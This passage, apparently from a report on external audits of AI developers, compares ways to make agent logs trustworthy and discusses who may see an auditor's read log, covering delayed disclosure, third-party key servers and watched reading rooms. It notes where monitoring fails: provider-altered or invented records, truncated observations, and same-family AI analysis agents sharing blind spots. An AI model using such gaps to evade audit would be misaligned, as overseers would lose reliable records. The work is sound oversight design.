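| 1 | Logs the provider controls | Changes by the provider or whoever runs the computers |
| 2 | Signed records in a hash tree, with outside witnesses to its roots | Records the provider invented before adding them |
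| 3 | Records made inside protected hardware that proves which software it runs | An attack on the hardware itself |

Ghanem and Al-Bander give a grade of 1 to transcripts that a developer writes, stores and hands over. They also grade who controls the auditor and whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An AI analysis agent from the same model family as the agents it examines gets at most 1, because it may miss the same things they do. This is a reason to have people or different software repeat the most important checks. The scale is a useful checklist, but its figures for how many faults each grade would catch are based on assumed values.

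A high grade doesn't mean a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these, the software had stopped exactly at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signed hash of such a reading would be valid evidence, but only about part of the page. They therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. For Ben, the statement might be "all tool calls from week 28, except three that contain legal advice". It could still be false, but it is easier to hold a developer accountable for a signed false statement than for an unexplained gap.

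### Who may see the read log

A read log protects users and trade secrets from overseers who snoop, but it also shows the developer what the overseers are investigating. Suppose Ben spends an afternoon reading records of tool calls that used stolen credentials, then asks for the alerts from the same hours. A developer that watches the log can guess his theory before he tests it. It could then prepare its staff for his questions, or find reasons to delay giving him the records he will probably want next. A company auditing its own employees doesn't have this problem, because the employees aren't investigating the company.

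The developer needs to know within minutes if a thief is using Ben's password. An alarm for stolen credentials can rely on the number of reads per hour, the computer they come from and any refused requests, without the names of the records. The developer needs those names mainly to investigate a suspected leak or tell users who accessed their data, which can often wait.

Delayed disclosure uses that difference. The key server adds each read to a hash tree immediately but gives the developer only the root. It releases the names of the records after a fixed time, such as 30 days, or when Ben publishes his report. With inclusion and consistency proofs, the developer can then check that nobody edited the log in the meantime. However, if Ben copies trade secrets on the first day, the developer may not find out which ones for a month. Delay is also pointless if the developer runs the key server,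 because the developer then sees every request as it arrives.

A third party could run the key server and hold the log instead. It would send the developer alarms and daily totals, and answer specific questions such as whether anyone opened R5 in July. If the encrypted records stay with the developer, it can still infer Ben's interests from what he downloads. He should therefore download a whole week's encrypted records at once and request only the keys he needs. The third party learns what Ben is reading, so it needs a duty of confidentiality towards him as well as the developer. Ben's organisation can check the third party's log against its own list of requests, as in the hospital system.

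Staff who watch evaluators work, as in OpenAI's summer pilot, can notice things that a server cannot record, such as someone photographing a screen. But a developer's employee in the room immediately sees what interests the investigators and may overhear their discussions. Employees who want to report a problem may also stay away. Unless the watcher takes notes, watching leaves no record to check later.

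For most records, a third party can hold the access log and disclose it after a delay, which protects the developer enough without exposing the investigation. Watching people as they read makes sense only for the few records where even a single photograph of the contents would be dangerous or extremely valuable. Even then, the watcher should work for the third party and tell the developer only about rule breaches.
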